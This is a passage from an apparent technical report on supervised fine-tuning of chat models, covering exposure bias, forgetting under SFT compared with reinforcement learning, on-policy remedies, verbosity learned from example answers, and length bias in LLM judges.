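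The best-known answer comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, as when a program learns to steer from recordings of a driver. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the average chance per step that the learner departs from the expert's choice, measured in situations that the expert encountered. Let J be the total cost over all the steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. Ross and Bagnell proved that

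$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where π is the learner and π* is the expert. As long as the learner stays on the expert's path, its chances of a first departure add up to at most Tε. After a departure it may be in situations that the data never covered, and in the worst case it gets all the remaining steps wrong, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two gives T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the extra cost, up to a constant factor, as the smaller of T and T²ε, because T steps can't cost more than T.

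For 500 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the bound allows 250 extra mistakes. If mistakes didn't make later ones more likely, the same learner would make half a mistake on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that quadratic growth can happen, citing a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen whose formula gives about 92 mistakes at these settings.

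The bound gives almost no information when applied to chat token by token. The training loss can be used as ε because −ln p is never smaller than 1 − p, which makes the loss an upper limit on the average chance that a token sampled by the model differs from the example's token. The Rufus-Air run ended at a loss of 0.34, so for a 500-token answer T²ε would be 85,000, although at most 500 tokens can be wrong. Most of the differences behind that 0.34 are also harmless, because another word would have done as well. The mechanism does apply to chat, in that the harm from an error depends on whether the model can recover from it.

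#### A worked example

Suppose that each token brings an independent 0.1% chance of leaving familiar text, meaning text of the kind the model saw in training. The share of 500-token answers that leave it at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

About 10% of 100-token answers contain at least one departure, compared with about 86% of 2,000-token answers. A departure rate that looks negligible per token therefore affects a large share of long answers.

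The effect on quality depends on how quickly the model returns to familiar text, if it returns at all. If it never does, an average of 107 of the 500 tokens lie outside familiar text. If it has a 10% chance of returning at each token, the average is about 5. The departure rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from recovery, which SFT on correct text does not directly train.

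The assumption of independence is a simplification, because departures from familiar text are likely to cluster in hard answers. If one answer in ten had a 1% chance of departing at each token and the others had none, the average rate would still be 0.1%, but only about 10% of answers would leave familiar text. An early slip can also make later ones more likely, as when a wrong product name leads to wrong instructions. Alternatively, the model may continue well after a slip, because its pretraining data included plenty of imperfect text.

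*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) provides some evidence of such recovery. In one experiment, language models continued from 100-token openings, some of which had their words shuffled. If errors always accumulated, the continuations of the shuffled openings should have been badly distorted, but they were still fairly good. This part of the work relied on reading samples from older models, and it doesn't show that models recover from factual errors. A chat model could return to fluent, grammatical text and still base the rest of its answer on a false first sentence.

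### Forgetting with off-policy and on-policy data

Training on answers the model didn't write can also damage abilities the data don't cover, which is usually called catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared how much forgetting SFT and reinforcement learning cause in *Retaining by Doing*.

The researchers trained each of four chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time. The tasks were IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the gain on the trained task and the average drop across the other two tasks, a set of harder mathematics problems and two tests of safe behaviour.

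For SFT, Chen and colleagues kept only the correct answers written by a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For reinforcement learning, the model being trained answered the questions itself and received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used both REINFORCE, the older and simpler algorithm, and GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the gain on the trained task and the second is the drop elsewhere, both in percentage points. A negative drop is a small improvement.

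| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

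SFT gained the most on IFEval, but on every task it did far more damage to performance elsewhere. Training on the larger model's MMLU examples lowered the Llama model's average score on everything else by 38.5 points.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, which made little difference except for Llama models on IFEval. They also tested REINFORCE, which, with rewards of 1 and 0, amounts to applying the SFT update to the model's own correct answers and ignoring the wrong ones. It learned less than GRPO but forgot little, which suggests that the source of the answers is the main factor.

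The answers also have to be regenerated during training. When Chen and colleagues had the initial model write all the answers in advance and then trained on the correct ones, forgetting was still severe. The answers were on-policy at the first step, but the model moved away from them as it trained. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch was enough to match or exceed the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Making the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, ten times smaller also reduced forgetting under SFT on the initial model's answers, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the task, even with more epochs.

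Chen and colleagues' explanation starts from the direction of the KL divergence. SFT penalises the model wherever it gives too little probability to the data, so the model has to spread probability over everything in the data and may take it from what it already did well. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the answers that the model produces. In a simulation where the model had one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, the SFT objective reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, while the reinforcement learning objective left it largely intact. With only a single curve, the order reversed, and SFT forgot slightly less (0.64 against 0.70). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation offers an intuition for the result and doesn't prove it.

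This evidence is limited for chat mainly because every task had answers that a program could check. The drops show that abilities disappeared, but not whether the models also picked up the length or tone of the larger model's responses.

### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

The title of the paper by Chu and colleagues has become a slogan for a broader claim. Under the changed rules, SFT lowered every score, while reinforcement learning, starting from the same scores, raised them all. Reinforcement learning raised the card game score from 11.5% to 15.0% and the navigation score from 80.8% to 91.8%. In the image versions of the two tasks, it raised scores by 3.0 and 9.3 points, respectively.

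The comparison does not cleanly separate SFT from reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a model that had already been through SFT, and found that it needed SFT to produce answers in a stable format. During reinforcement learning, a checking program also gave the model feedback on its errors, and the model could try again. They report that allowing more attempts improved generalisation, so some of reinforcement learning's advantage probably came from the feedback.

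Nie suggests that the method matters less than the states it trains on. SFT uses states from the dataset, while reinforcement learning uses states the model reaches itself. If this is right, SFT should be harmful when the dataset's states are far from the model's own or the training is too aggressive, and harmless otherwise.

Nie tested this by training Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and checking what it retained on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Mild SFT raised the GSM8K score from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no forgetting. Deliberately harsh SFT lowered GSM8K to 42.0% and MMLU from 43.6% to 36.4%. Reinforcement learning raised GSM8K to 47.2%, also with very little forgetting. SFT therefore produced the best GSM8K score, which fits the view that it isn't inherently destructive. But this is one tiny model and one task,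 and differences of two or three points could well be chance.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data, since reinforcement learning typically samples eight answers to each question while SFT trains on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with both methods and tested it on 12 tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per question, written by the stronger model Qwen3-14B, matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. SFT transferred better when the answers came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning than when they came from Qwen3-14B.

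Hou and colleagues then increased the amount of SFT data. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT did almost as well as reinforcement learning on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 answers with wrong results, to match the total number reinforcement learning had produced, SFT did equally well. They suggest that these answers still contain useful intermediate steps. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of its data came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

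They attribute the effect of dataset size to rare solution methods. A language model sorted the training answers into 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often, and successfully, on other tasks.

This is good evidence that the slogan is too strong, but the winning recipe depends on reinforcement learning, which has to be run first to obtain 90% of the answers. Some of the differences in score may also come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, guessing would score about 10%. The model fine-tuned on single answers from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. A score as low as 1.1% suggests that the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers. That would be a real failure in use, but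 it isn't the same as being unable to reason outside mathematics.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning, like SFT, lowered some scores on other tasks. The affected tasks often differed between the two models. For SFT, they used answers from Qwen3-32B. The Qwen student got worse on many tasks but improved on some, and it did better than the models trained with reinforcement learning on one set of hard science questions. The Gemma student got worse on everything outside mathematics, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the poorer match between Gemma and a teacher from another model family. Their learning rate for SFT was also fifty times the rate for reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the forgetting.

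SFT seems to generalise poorly in its most common form, which uses one answer per question from an unrelated model and a fairly high learning rate. The evidence that it must generalise poorly in every form is weak. Reinforcement learning produces suitable data automatically, because its answers always come from the current model.

### Training on the model's own correct answers

If the problem is training on answers the model did not write, the simplest remedy is to train the model on its own answers. In the per-epoch version that Chen and colleagues tested, the model answers the training prompts, a program discards the wrong answers, the model trains on the rest for one epoch, and the cycle repeats.

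Training only on the model's own correct answers gives it no help with problems it never solves and little with those it rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts produce at least one correct answer only about 8% of the time, and 128 attempts do so about 72% of the time. The filtered data therefore lean towards problems the model could already solve.

On-policy data help preserve the model's existing behaviour, including its faults. In chat, a correctness check doesn't remove answers that are right but rambling. The methods below are meant to keep the information in the expert's answers while changing the wording.

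### Rewriting the example answers

A developer can give the model a question and an expert's answer and ask it to rewrite the answer in its own words. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewrite is probable text for the model when the prompt includes the expert's answer and the rewriting instructions. In SFT and later use, the prompt contains only the question, and the same text may be quite improbable. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that rewrites can look like the model's style to a human reader and still differ statistically from the model's own output.

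Wang and colleagues therefore trained a separate rewriter for each model they wanted to fine-tune:

1. They added a small set of LoRA parameters to a frozen copy of the model.
2. This rewriter saw a question and the expert's solution and produced several rewrites.
3. A program checked each final answer, and a language model judged the reasoning. A rewrite that failed either check earned no reward.
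4. Rewrites that passed earned more if the original model found them probable given the question alone, and if they differed in meaning from one another.
5. The trained rewriter then went through a new set of 50,000 examples. Where a rewrite failed the checks, the expert's original answer stayed in the data.

Training on the rewritten data reduced forgetting for all three models but didn't eliminate it for any of them. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordinary SFT raised the average mathematics score from 18.9 to 21.8 but lowered the average on general benchmarks from 45.2 to 37.3. SFT on the rewritten data reached 21.1 on mathematics and kept 43.2 on the general benchmarks. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scored higher than ordinary SFT on both, with 16.5 against 15.4 on mathematics and 37.6 against 32.8 on the general benchmarks.

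Zhang and colleagues reach a similar goal without training a rewriter. In their method, Hinted Decoding, two versions of the same model write one answer together, token by token. One version is given the question and the expert's answer, and the other is given only the question. When the informed version's prediction of the next token is uncertain, which often means that the choice affects only style, the uninformed version has more influence. When the prediction is confident, it determines the token. After the reasoning ends, the uninformed version writes the final result alone. If the reasoning has gone wrong, the result should be wrong too, so a checker can discard the example.

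Both methods lose their effect where it is most needed, when the model's own answers are poor. A weak model fails more rewrites, so Wang and colleagues' rule leaves more of the original answers in the data. These are likely to be for the hard questions, where the model's answers differ most from the expert's. Hinted Decoding discards the examples whose rewrites fail. Both methods also depend on checking the result, which is easy for mathematics but much harder for advice on a difficult letter.

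### Rewriting by repeated sampling

*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) improves on a single rewrite by making many small revisions and favouring those that the model is more likely to produce. The method builds each new answer in blocks. For each block, the model is given the question, the expert's solution and the answer so far, and continues the answer in its own words. The program then picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the old version with the new one.

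The comparison uses the probability of each version given the question alone, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step was to produce it. If the rewriting step was equally likely to produce either version, the program always accepts a new version that is twice as probable as the old one, and accepts one that is half as probable half the time. After ten steps, the program keeps the current version of the block and moves on to the next. If the procedure ran for long enough and every revision preserved the expert's content, it would sample from the model's own distribution restricted to answers equivalent to the expert's.

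Karan and colleagues compared this with ordinary SFT, a single rewrite, GRPO and self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that is given the expert's answer guides the one that isn't. Each cell gives the accuracy on the new task, then the average on tests of earlier abilities, both in per cent.

| Training | Chemistry, 7B model | Hard mathematics, 3B model | Medicine, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
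| None | 34.3 / 59.7 | 31.5 / 42.2 | 35.3 / 59.7 |
| SFT on expert answers | 61.8 / 52.0 | 24.3 / 38.9 | 44.8 / 35.3 |
| SFT on single rewrites | 61.3 / 55.8 | not reported | 45.7 / 51.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 26.7 / 40.4 | 46.6 / 50.1 |
| GRPO | not reported | 45.7 / 41.4 | not reported |
| SFT on sampled answers | 66.0 / 58.6 | 49.5 / 42.0 | 45.8 / 51.6 |

In mathematics, training on correct expert solutions made the model worse, while training on the sampled versions of those solutions raised its accuracy by 18 points. Sampled answers have a smaller lead over the other methods in chemistry, and in medicine self-distillation scored slightly higher on the new task. With 600 and 1,000 test questions, some of these differences could be due to chance. The averages also don't show that, in the medical training, sampled answers reduced general knowledge more than ordinary SFT did.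 The MMLU score fell from 68.7% before training to 52.3% with sampled answers and 61.4% with ordinary SFT.

The new data suit only the model that produced them. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on answers they had adapted to another model, Olmo, it performed worse than with any of the other methods. Producing the data also takes substantial computation, which grows with the square of the answer's length for a fixed block size. A single answer of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires generating well over 100,000 tokens.

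If the model is poor at the task, the method relies on the model to follow a solution it couldn't have found itself. When the model misreads the solution, the sampler may keep a fluent mistake over a correct but unfamiliar step, because the acceptance rule favors text the model considers probable. The theory rules this out by assuming that every revision preserves the expert's content. In practice, Karan and colleagues rely on instructions in the prompt to preserve it, which they found sufficient on their tasks.

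### On-policy distillation

The remedies so far change the answers, but the model still trains on finished text. On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias directly. The model in training, called the student, writes part of an answer. A teacher model then predicts what should come next from that point, and the student trains on that prediction. Training then uses the right-hand of the two averages above, with the teacher in place of the good writer.

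The idea goes back to DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm proposed by Ross and colleagues. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation the learner reached with the correct action, and the labelled situations are added to the dataset for the next round of training. For this kind of training, Ross and colleagues replace the T² in the bound with uT, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total number of mistakes if the expert takes over right after it. With 500 steps, an error rate of 0.1% in the learner's own situations and a u of 10, the bound is 5 extra mistakes instead of 250.

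Nie tried on-policy distillation with a teacher damaged by harsh SFT. The teacher scored 42.0% on GSM8K, 24.5% on TruthfulQA and 36.4% on MMLU, and the student beat it on all three, with 46.6%, 27.5% and 43.0%. A student can beat its teacher because it learns the teacher's next steps without having to visit the states that the teacher's own answers lead to. But the model before SFT scored 44.8%, 30.0% and 43.6% on the same tests, so most of the student's lead came from avoiding the teacher's damage, and it learned little that was new.

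The teacher's guidance worked when it wrote a short continuation, but when it supplied only its probabilities for the next token, the student's GSM8K score fell to 4.0%. Self-distillation can also fail. On hard mathematics, it lowered the model's score from 31.5% to 26.7%, as the table shows.

A poor student causes trouble here because the teacher has to continue from the student's text. If the first lines are confused, the teacher's own predictions may be unreliable, since it would never have written those lines itself. This corresponds to a large u in the bound. When a single mistake can ruin the rest of the answer even if the teacher takes over, u approaches T and the advantage over ordinary imitation disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, even a learner that can consult the expert at any time does no better than one that only copies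 recorded demonstrations.

Ross and colleagues allow for this by letting the expert keep partial control in the early rounds, so that the learner doesn't collect data in situations a better learner would never reach. A short stage of ordinary SFT can serve the same purpose for a chat model, and Chu and colleagues used it this way before reinforcement learning.

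## How fine-tuning teaches verbosity

The length of a chat model's answers depends on how probable the end-of-turn marker is at each position. If the probability were 1% at every position, answers would average 100 tokens. At a third of a percent, they would average 300.

Suppose a training question asks for the capital of Peru, and the example answer begins "The capital is Lima." before going on to the city's history and population. The first sentence answers the question, but the next token in the example starts another sentence. Training therefore lowers the probability of the end-of-response marker at the point where a short answer would end.

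The model learns openings, lists, caveats and closing summaries in the same way, and these also affect when it stops. Examples that say "Here are five reasons" rarely end at the second reason. If most examples end with a summary or an offer of help, the model learns that the end-of-turn marker is likely mainly after such a sentence, so it tends to write one before it stops.

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2024) tested whether answer length comes from the fine-tuning examples. The researchers took 180,000 chat examples and made three training sets by removing all answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model, GLM-4-9B, on each set and asked the resulting models for articles of up to 4,000 words. The models' maximum lengths were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 words added only about 3,400 answers, or 1.9% of the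 original examples, but doubled the maximum length. Pretraining had included much longer texts, so the limit seems to come from fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that models learn a maximum length from their examples. It doesn't show that they pad simple answers, because every test prompt asked for a long text.

### The right average length and the wrong length for the question

A hypothetical dataset has 100 examples. Eighty prompts ask for an explanation, and each has a 350-token answer. The other twenty are one-line questions with 10-token answers. Two models trained on this dataset could behave as follows.

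| | Example answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations (80 prompts) | 350 tokens | 350 tokens | 282 tokens |
| One-line questions (20 prompts) | 10 tokens | 10 tokens | 282 tokens |
| Average | 282 tokens | 282 tokens | 282 tokens |

Both models match the average length of the examples, but Model B answers a one-line question with 272 tokens too many. This failure barely raises the loss, because the short answers make up only 200 of the 28,200 answer tokens. Suppose Model A gives the end-of-turn marker a probability of 0.9 after a complete short answer, and Model B gives it 0.01. Model B's loss is then 4.5 higher on each of the twenty markers, which raises its average loss by only 0.003.

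A real pretrained model would probably learn the difference from twenty clear examples, since it has already seen many short answers to short questions. Model B's behaviour is more likely if the dataset has almost no short answers, or if its writers padded the short ones to match the rest, in which case padding lowers the loss.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* that finished chatbots pad short answers. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a short reply, with a minimal sufficient answer to each, and counted how many characters longer each model's answer was than the minimal one. The table gives the median excess for four of the 76 models.

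| Model | Unclear or empty input | Short factual question | One-line code request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest excess overall. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it replied with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added the planet's diameter and other facts. Newer models were slightly more verbose on average, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could be chance. Differences between types of request are more informative than release date. Grok 4 Fast added almost nothing to a line of code but a good deal to a simple fact, so a single verbosity figure for a model would not show which requests it answers at too much length.

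These results can't isolate the effect of SFT, because developers usually train such models further with preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Long reasoning traces in chat data

Developers often have a good reason to include long answers. A reasoning trace, which is a model's written working with its checks and false starts, can teach a model to solve harder problems. In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) report adding such traces to the SFT data for Mistral AI's general chat models. They tried several proportions and paired the traces with carefully written system prompts. A larger share improved scores on science and mathematics benchmarks but also led to excessive reflection, internal monologues and backtracking, which they considered unnatural in a general chat model.

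Liu and colleagues print an example in which the model solves a problem about number bases, says "Wait, but let's check another way", and goes through the working again before giving the answer. Some of this checking may be useful in mathematics, but the same routine would be tiresome in a reply about opening hours. They give no figures for the benchmark gains or for how often the unwanted behaviour occurs, so they establish that there is a trade-off but not how large it is.

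*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) reports a similar effect with OpenR1-15K, a dataset of long reasoning answers. After standard SFT, the model's responses closely matched the dataset's in length and monologue style. On two other datasets, however, the fine-tuned models that wrote longer responses were generally more accurate. A model can learn both useful reasoning and a rambling style from the same examples, and learning either one lowers the training loss.

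### Judges that favour longer answers

Selecting which answers to train on can add to the verbosity a model learns by imitation. Suppose a developer generates two equally good answers to each prompt, one of 200 tokens and one of 300, and trains on the one a judge picks. If the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time, the chosen answers average 270 tokens, 8% more than the 250 expected if length had no effect. If the developer repeats the process with each new model and the same proportions hold, the average reaches 367 tokens after five rounds. Choosing a checkpoint by its win rate can have the same effect, which is why Kaur and colleagues corrected their win rates for length.

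Selection by a judge doesn't always favour length, though. AlpaGasus filters training data by keeping only the examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo scores at least 4.5 out of 5. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had given only 3.5 to most of the 1,000 longest answers in a well-known dataset, so the filter would have rejected them.

AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Kaur and colleagues used, clearly favored longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared new answers from the benchmark's baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, with its standard answers. The model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Some of that difference may reflect useful detail, but a benchmark is easy to game if one sentence in the prompt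 can change the score this much.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues estimated what the win rate would be if the two models' answers had the same length. They first fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x* is

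$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is a model's general quality, z is its answer, and φ is how strongly the verdict depends on length. The last term allows the models to differ more on some instructions than on others. Tanh flattens out for large differences, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. The logistic function turns the total into a probability.

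The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted chance of winning over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's answer is a standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.76, which raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 68%.

The correction narrowed the range of win rates for the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation is suggestive but not certain, because the comparison covers 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07.

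The regression can remove only the part of a verdict that correlates with length. If a model's longer answers are also more complete, the judge's choices alone can't show whether it rewarded length or completeness, so the correction may remove deserved credit. The regression also can't detect padding that both models share, because the length term is zero when two padded answers are equally long. Dubois and colleagues did not try to correct for a judge's preference for lists or for its own writing.

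The correction also let developers cheat in a new way, by cutting a model's weaker answers down to a few characters so that the regression attributed their losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

### Length bias in current judges

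Two audits from 2026 measured length bias in individual judges, with conflicting results. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found that on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. They concluded that length bias has become much smaller since 2023, though they tested only one set of judging instructions.

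These correlations are surprisingly low. If better answers tend to be somewhat longer, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges still preferred longer answers when it matched each verdict to the answer that was longer, and not just to the first or second position. Only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for added filler but rewarded real completeness, while the other three judges favoured length regardless of content. A new judge may also have this bias, which a developer can easily test for by adding filler to some answers and checking whether their win rate rises.

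### Padding and uncertainty

A model may also write more when it doesn't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions with correct answers of one to three tokens and told them to answer as concisely as possible. They counted any longer response as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose responses to 29% of the questions on average, and to 50% of those about books and film scripts. Some verbose responses restated the question or used vague wording, while others listed several possible answers or added needless details or formatting.

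On questions about research papers, concise responses contained 62.8% of the words in the correct answer, averaged over the models, while verbose ones contained 42.4%. On the other four datasets, the gap was between 9 and 13 percentage points. Extra words can raise a response's score on this measure but can't lower it, so the real difference in quality may be larger. Zhang and colleagues also examined uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with the length of the response.

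One explanation for verbosity starts with the first token. When the model is confident, one informative token is much more likely than the others. When it is uncertain, the probability is spread over many candidates, and a safe but uninformative token may come first, such as the start of a restatement of the question. The model can't end the sentence there, so it continues.

This is a correlation, and a hard question might cause both the error and the extra words. The study also didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning. Borisov and colleagues chose questions that almost any chatbot could answer, so uncertainty can't explain much of the padding they measured, which looks more like a learned habit.

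### The case for long examples

Training on longer answers can help when the original examples are too short. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on LIMA's hand-picked examples in 46.3% of comparisons, and preferred the LIMA model's in 28.3%. In a separate study with 425 human judgments, the model trained on long answers had a win rate of 71.0% against one trained on all of Alpaca. The evaluators were told to ignore length.

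Zhao and colleagues ran several tests to rule out length alone as the explanation. In one, they stopped two rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, so that all the answers were about equally long, and GPT-4 still preferred theirs. In another, they raised the token limit for their best Llama-2-7B model. Its average answer grew by 38%, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 7.88% to 7.83%. Over most of one training run, answers became shorter while the win rate rose.

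The first of these tests is fairly weak, since a model that has to continue past the natural end of its answer is likely to ramble. On AlpacaEval, training on the longest answers tripled the average length compared with training on all of Alpaca, but raised the win rate only from 2.7% to 3.2%, which could be chance. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the same examples to improve their structure and detail, the model trained on them reached 6.0%, with slightly shorter answers than the model trained on the originals.

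Longer training examples seem to help when they supply missing content, but there is little reason to expect a benefit from lengthening examples that are already complete. The model trained on all of Alpaca wrote answers less than a third as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, so it had room to add useful content. LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest from Alpaca, yet the model trained on them did worse. Harada and colleagues also found only a modest link between the length of training answers and benchmark gains.

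### Telling useful length from padding

Zhang and colleagues define a response as verbose if it could be shorter without losing meaning. To apply this definition, a developer can have an editor or another model shorten an answer, then check whether the short version is still correct and complete. The developer can test the check itself by removing a necessary step from an answer. If the shortened answer still passes, the check can't reliably distinguish padding from necessary content.

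To test how length affects accuracy on questions with checkable answers, researchers should compare longer and shorter answers to the same questions. Otherwise, hard questions may lead to both longer answers and more errors, which can make length look harmful even where the extra working helps. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI (2026) compared models for images and text on eight groups of tasks, adjusting for length. General wordiness did not improve accuracy in any group. Long reasoning did better than the company's concise model in four groups at two billion parameters, but in only one at four billion.

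Verbosity is harder to judge in open-ended advice, because readers need different information. In an answer about a painkiller, a warning about kidney disease is irrelevant to most users but may be the most important sentence for a few. Borisov and colleagues avoided this problem by using only prompts for which a short answer was clearly enough. Developers whose users ask for advice will have to decide what those users need before they can measure verbosity.

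### Remedies for verbosity

The invented dataset suggests balancing answer lengths by question type. A developer would group the prompts by the kind of answer they need, check the lengths within each group rather than the overall average, and add short answers where they are appropriate. Another option is to average the loss within each answer first and then across answers. In the example, this would raise the short answers' share of the loss weight from 0.7% to 20%. *LongWriter* gives indirect support for balancing, since a small share of the examples in its experiment had a large effect on length. But the experiment tested long answers, so the benefit of balancing for short ones is still an inference.

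There is more direct evidence for shortening the examples. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the 1,000 longest examples from a second dataset, Evol-Instruct, the trained model's answers became 31% shorter and its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 4.1% to 5.1%. The rewriting also changed the content and structure, so the improvement can't be attributed to brevity alone. Long examples need to be rewritten rather than simply cut, because an example that breaks off halfway teaches the model to stop halfway.

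DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports a much larger reduction in tokens from training on concise, correct data. Its four-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 tokens per answer and scored 69.1%, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens and scored 70.4%. However, the company curated data for an earlier stage than SFT, and the two models differ in many other ways. The result shows that very short answers can be nearly as accurate on these tests, but it doesn't show how many tokens a chat developer would save by trimming SFT data.

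Liu and colleagues found that plain SFT on reasoning data left their smallest reasoning model, with three billion parameters, "overly verbose", with repetition and answers that never ended. They reduced the problem by then training the model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every next token. These probabilities show how likely the teacher would be to stop at each position in an answer, whereas a single example shows only where one answer stopped.

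Instructions such as "be concise" require no training, but their effect varies between models. Zhao and colleagues found prompts that changed the length of Mistral-7B's answers, but none that they tried worked on Llama-2-7B. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) also found that length instructions worked inconsistently across models. It got better answers at a similar length by combining them with a guarded rule for stopping early. Savings reached 62% of tokens in programming and 48% in science. Stopping early can still cut off a sentence or a list, and a fixed limit doesn't adjust to how much information each request needs.

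If a second model is available, it can answer the questions that the first model answered verbosely. Zhang and colleagues discarded verbose responses from Mistral-7B and sent those questions to GPT-4o. On the questions about research papers, this reduced the share of verbose responses to 16.6%, compared with 63.8% for Mistral-7B alone and 31.8% for GPT-4o alone. The method works best for questions with short answers, where a token count is enough to identify a verbose response.

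## How fine-tuning teaches overconfidence

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers misleading by making them sound surer than they should. This can happen when the example answers state facts that the model doesn't know. The model learns the flat, factual tone of the examples much faster than the facts, and learning the tone alone lowers the loss.

A model's "confidence" can refer to the wording of its answer, the figure it gives when asked how sure it is, or the probabilities it assigns to its tokens. A model can be confident in one of these senses and not in another, and the evidence that fine-tuning distorts confidence is much better for wording than for token probabilities.

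### Wording, stated confidence and token probabilities

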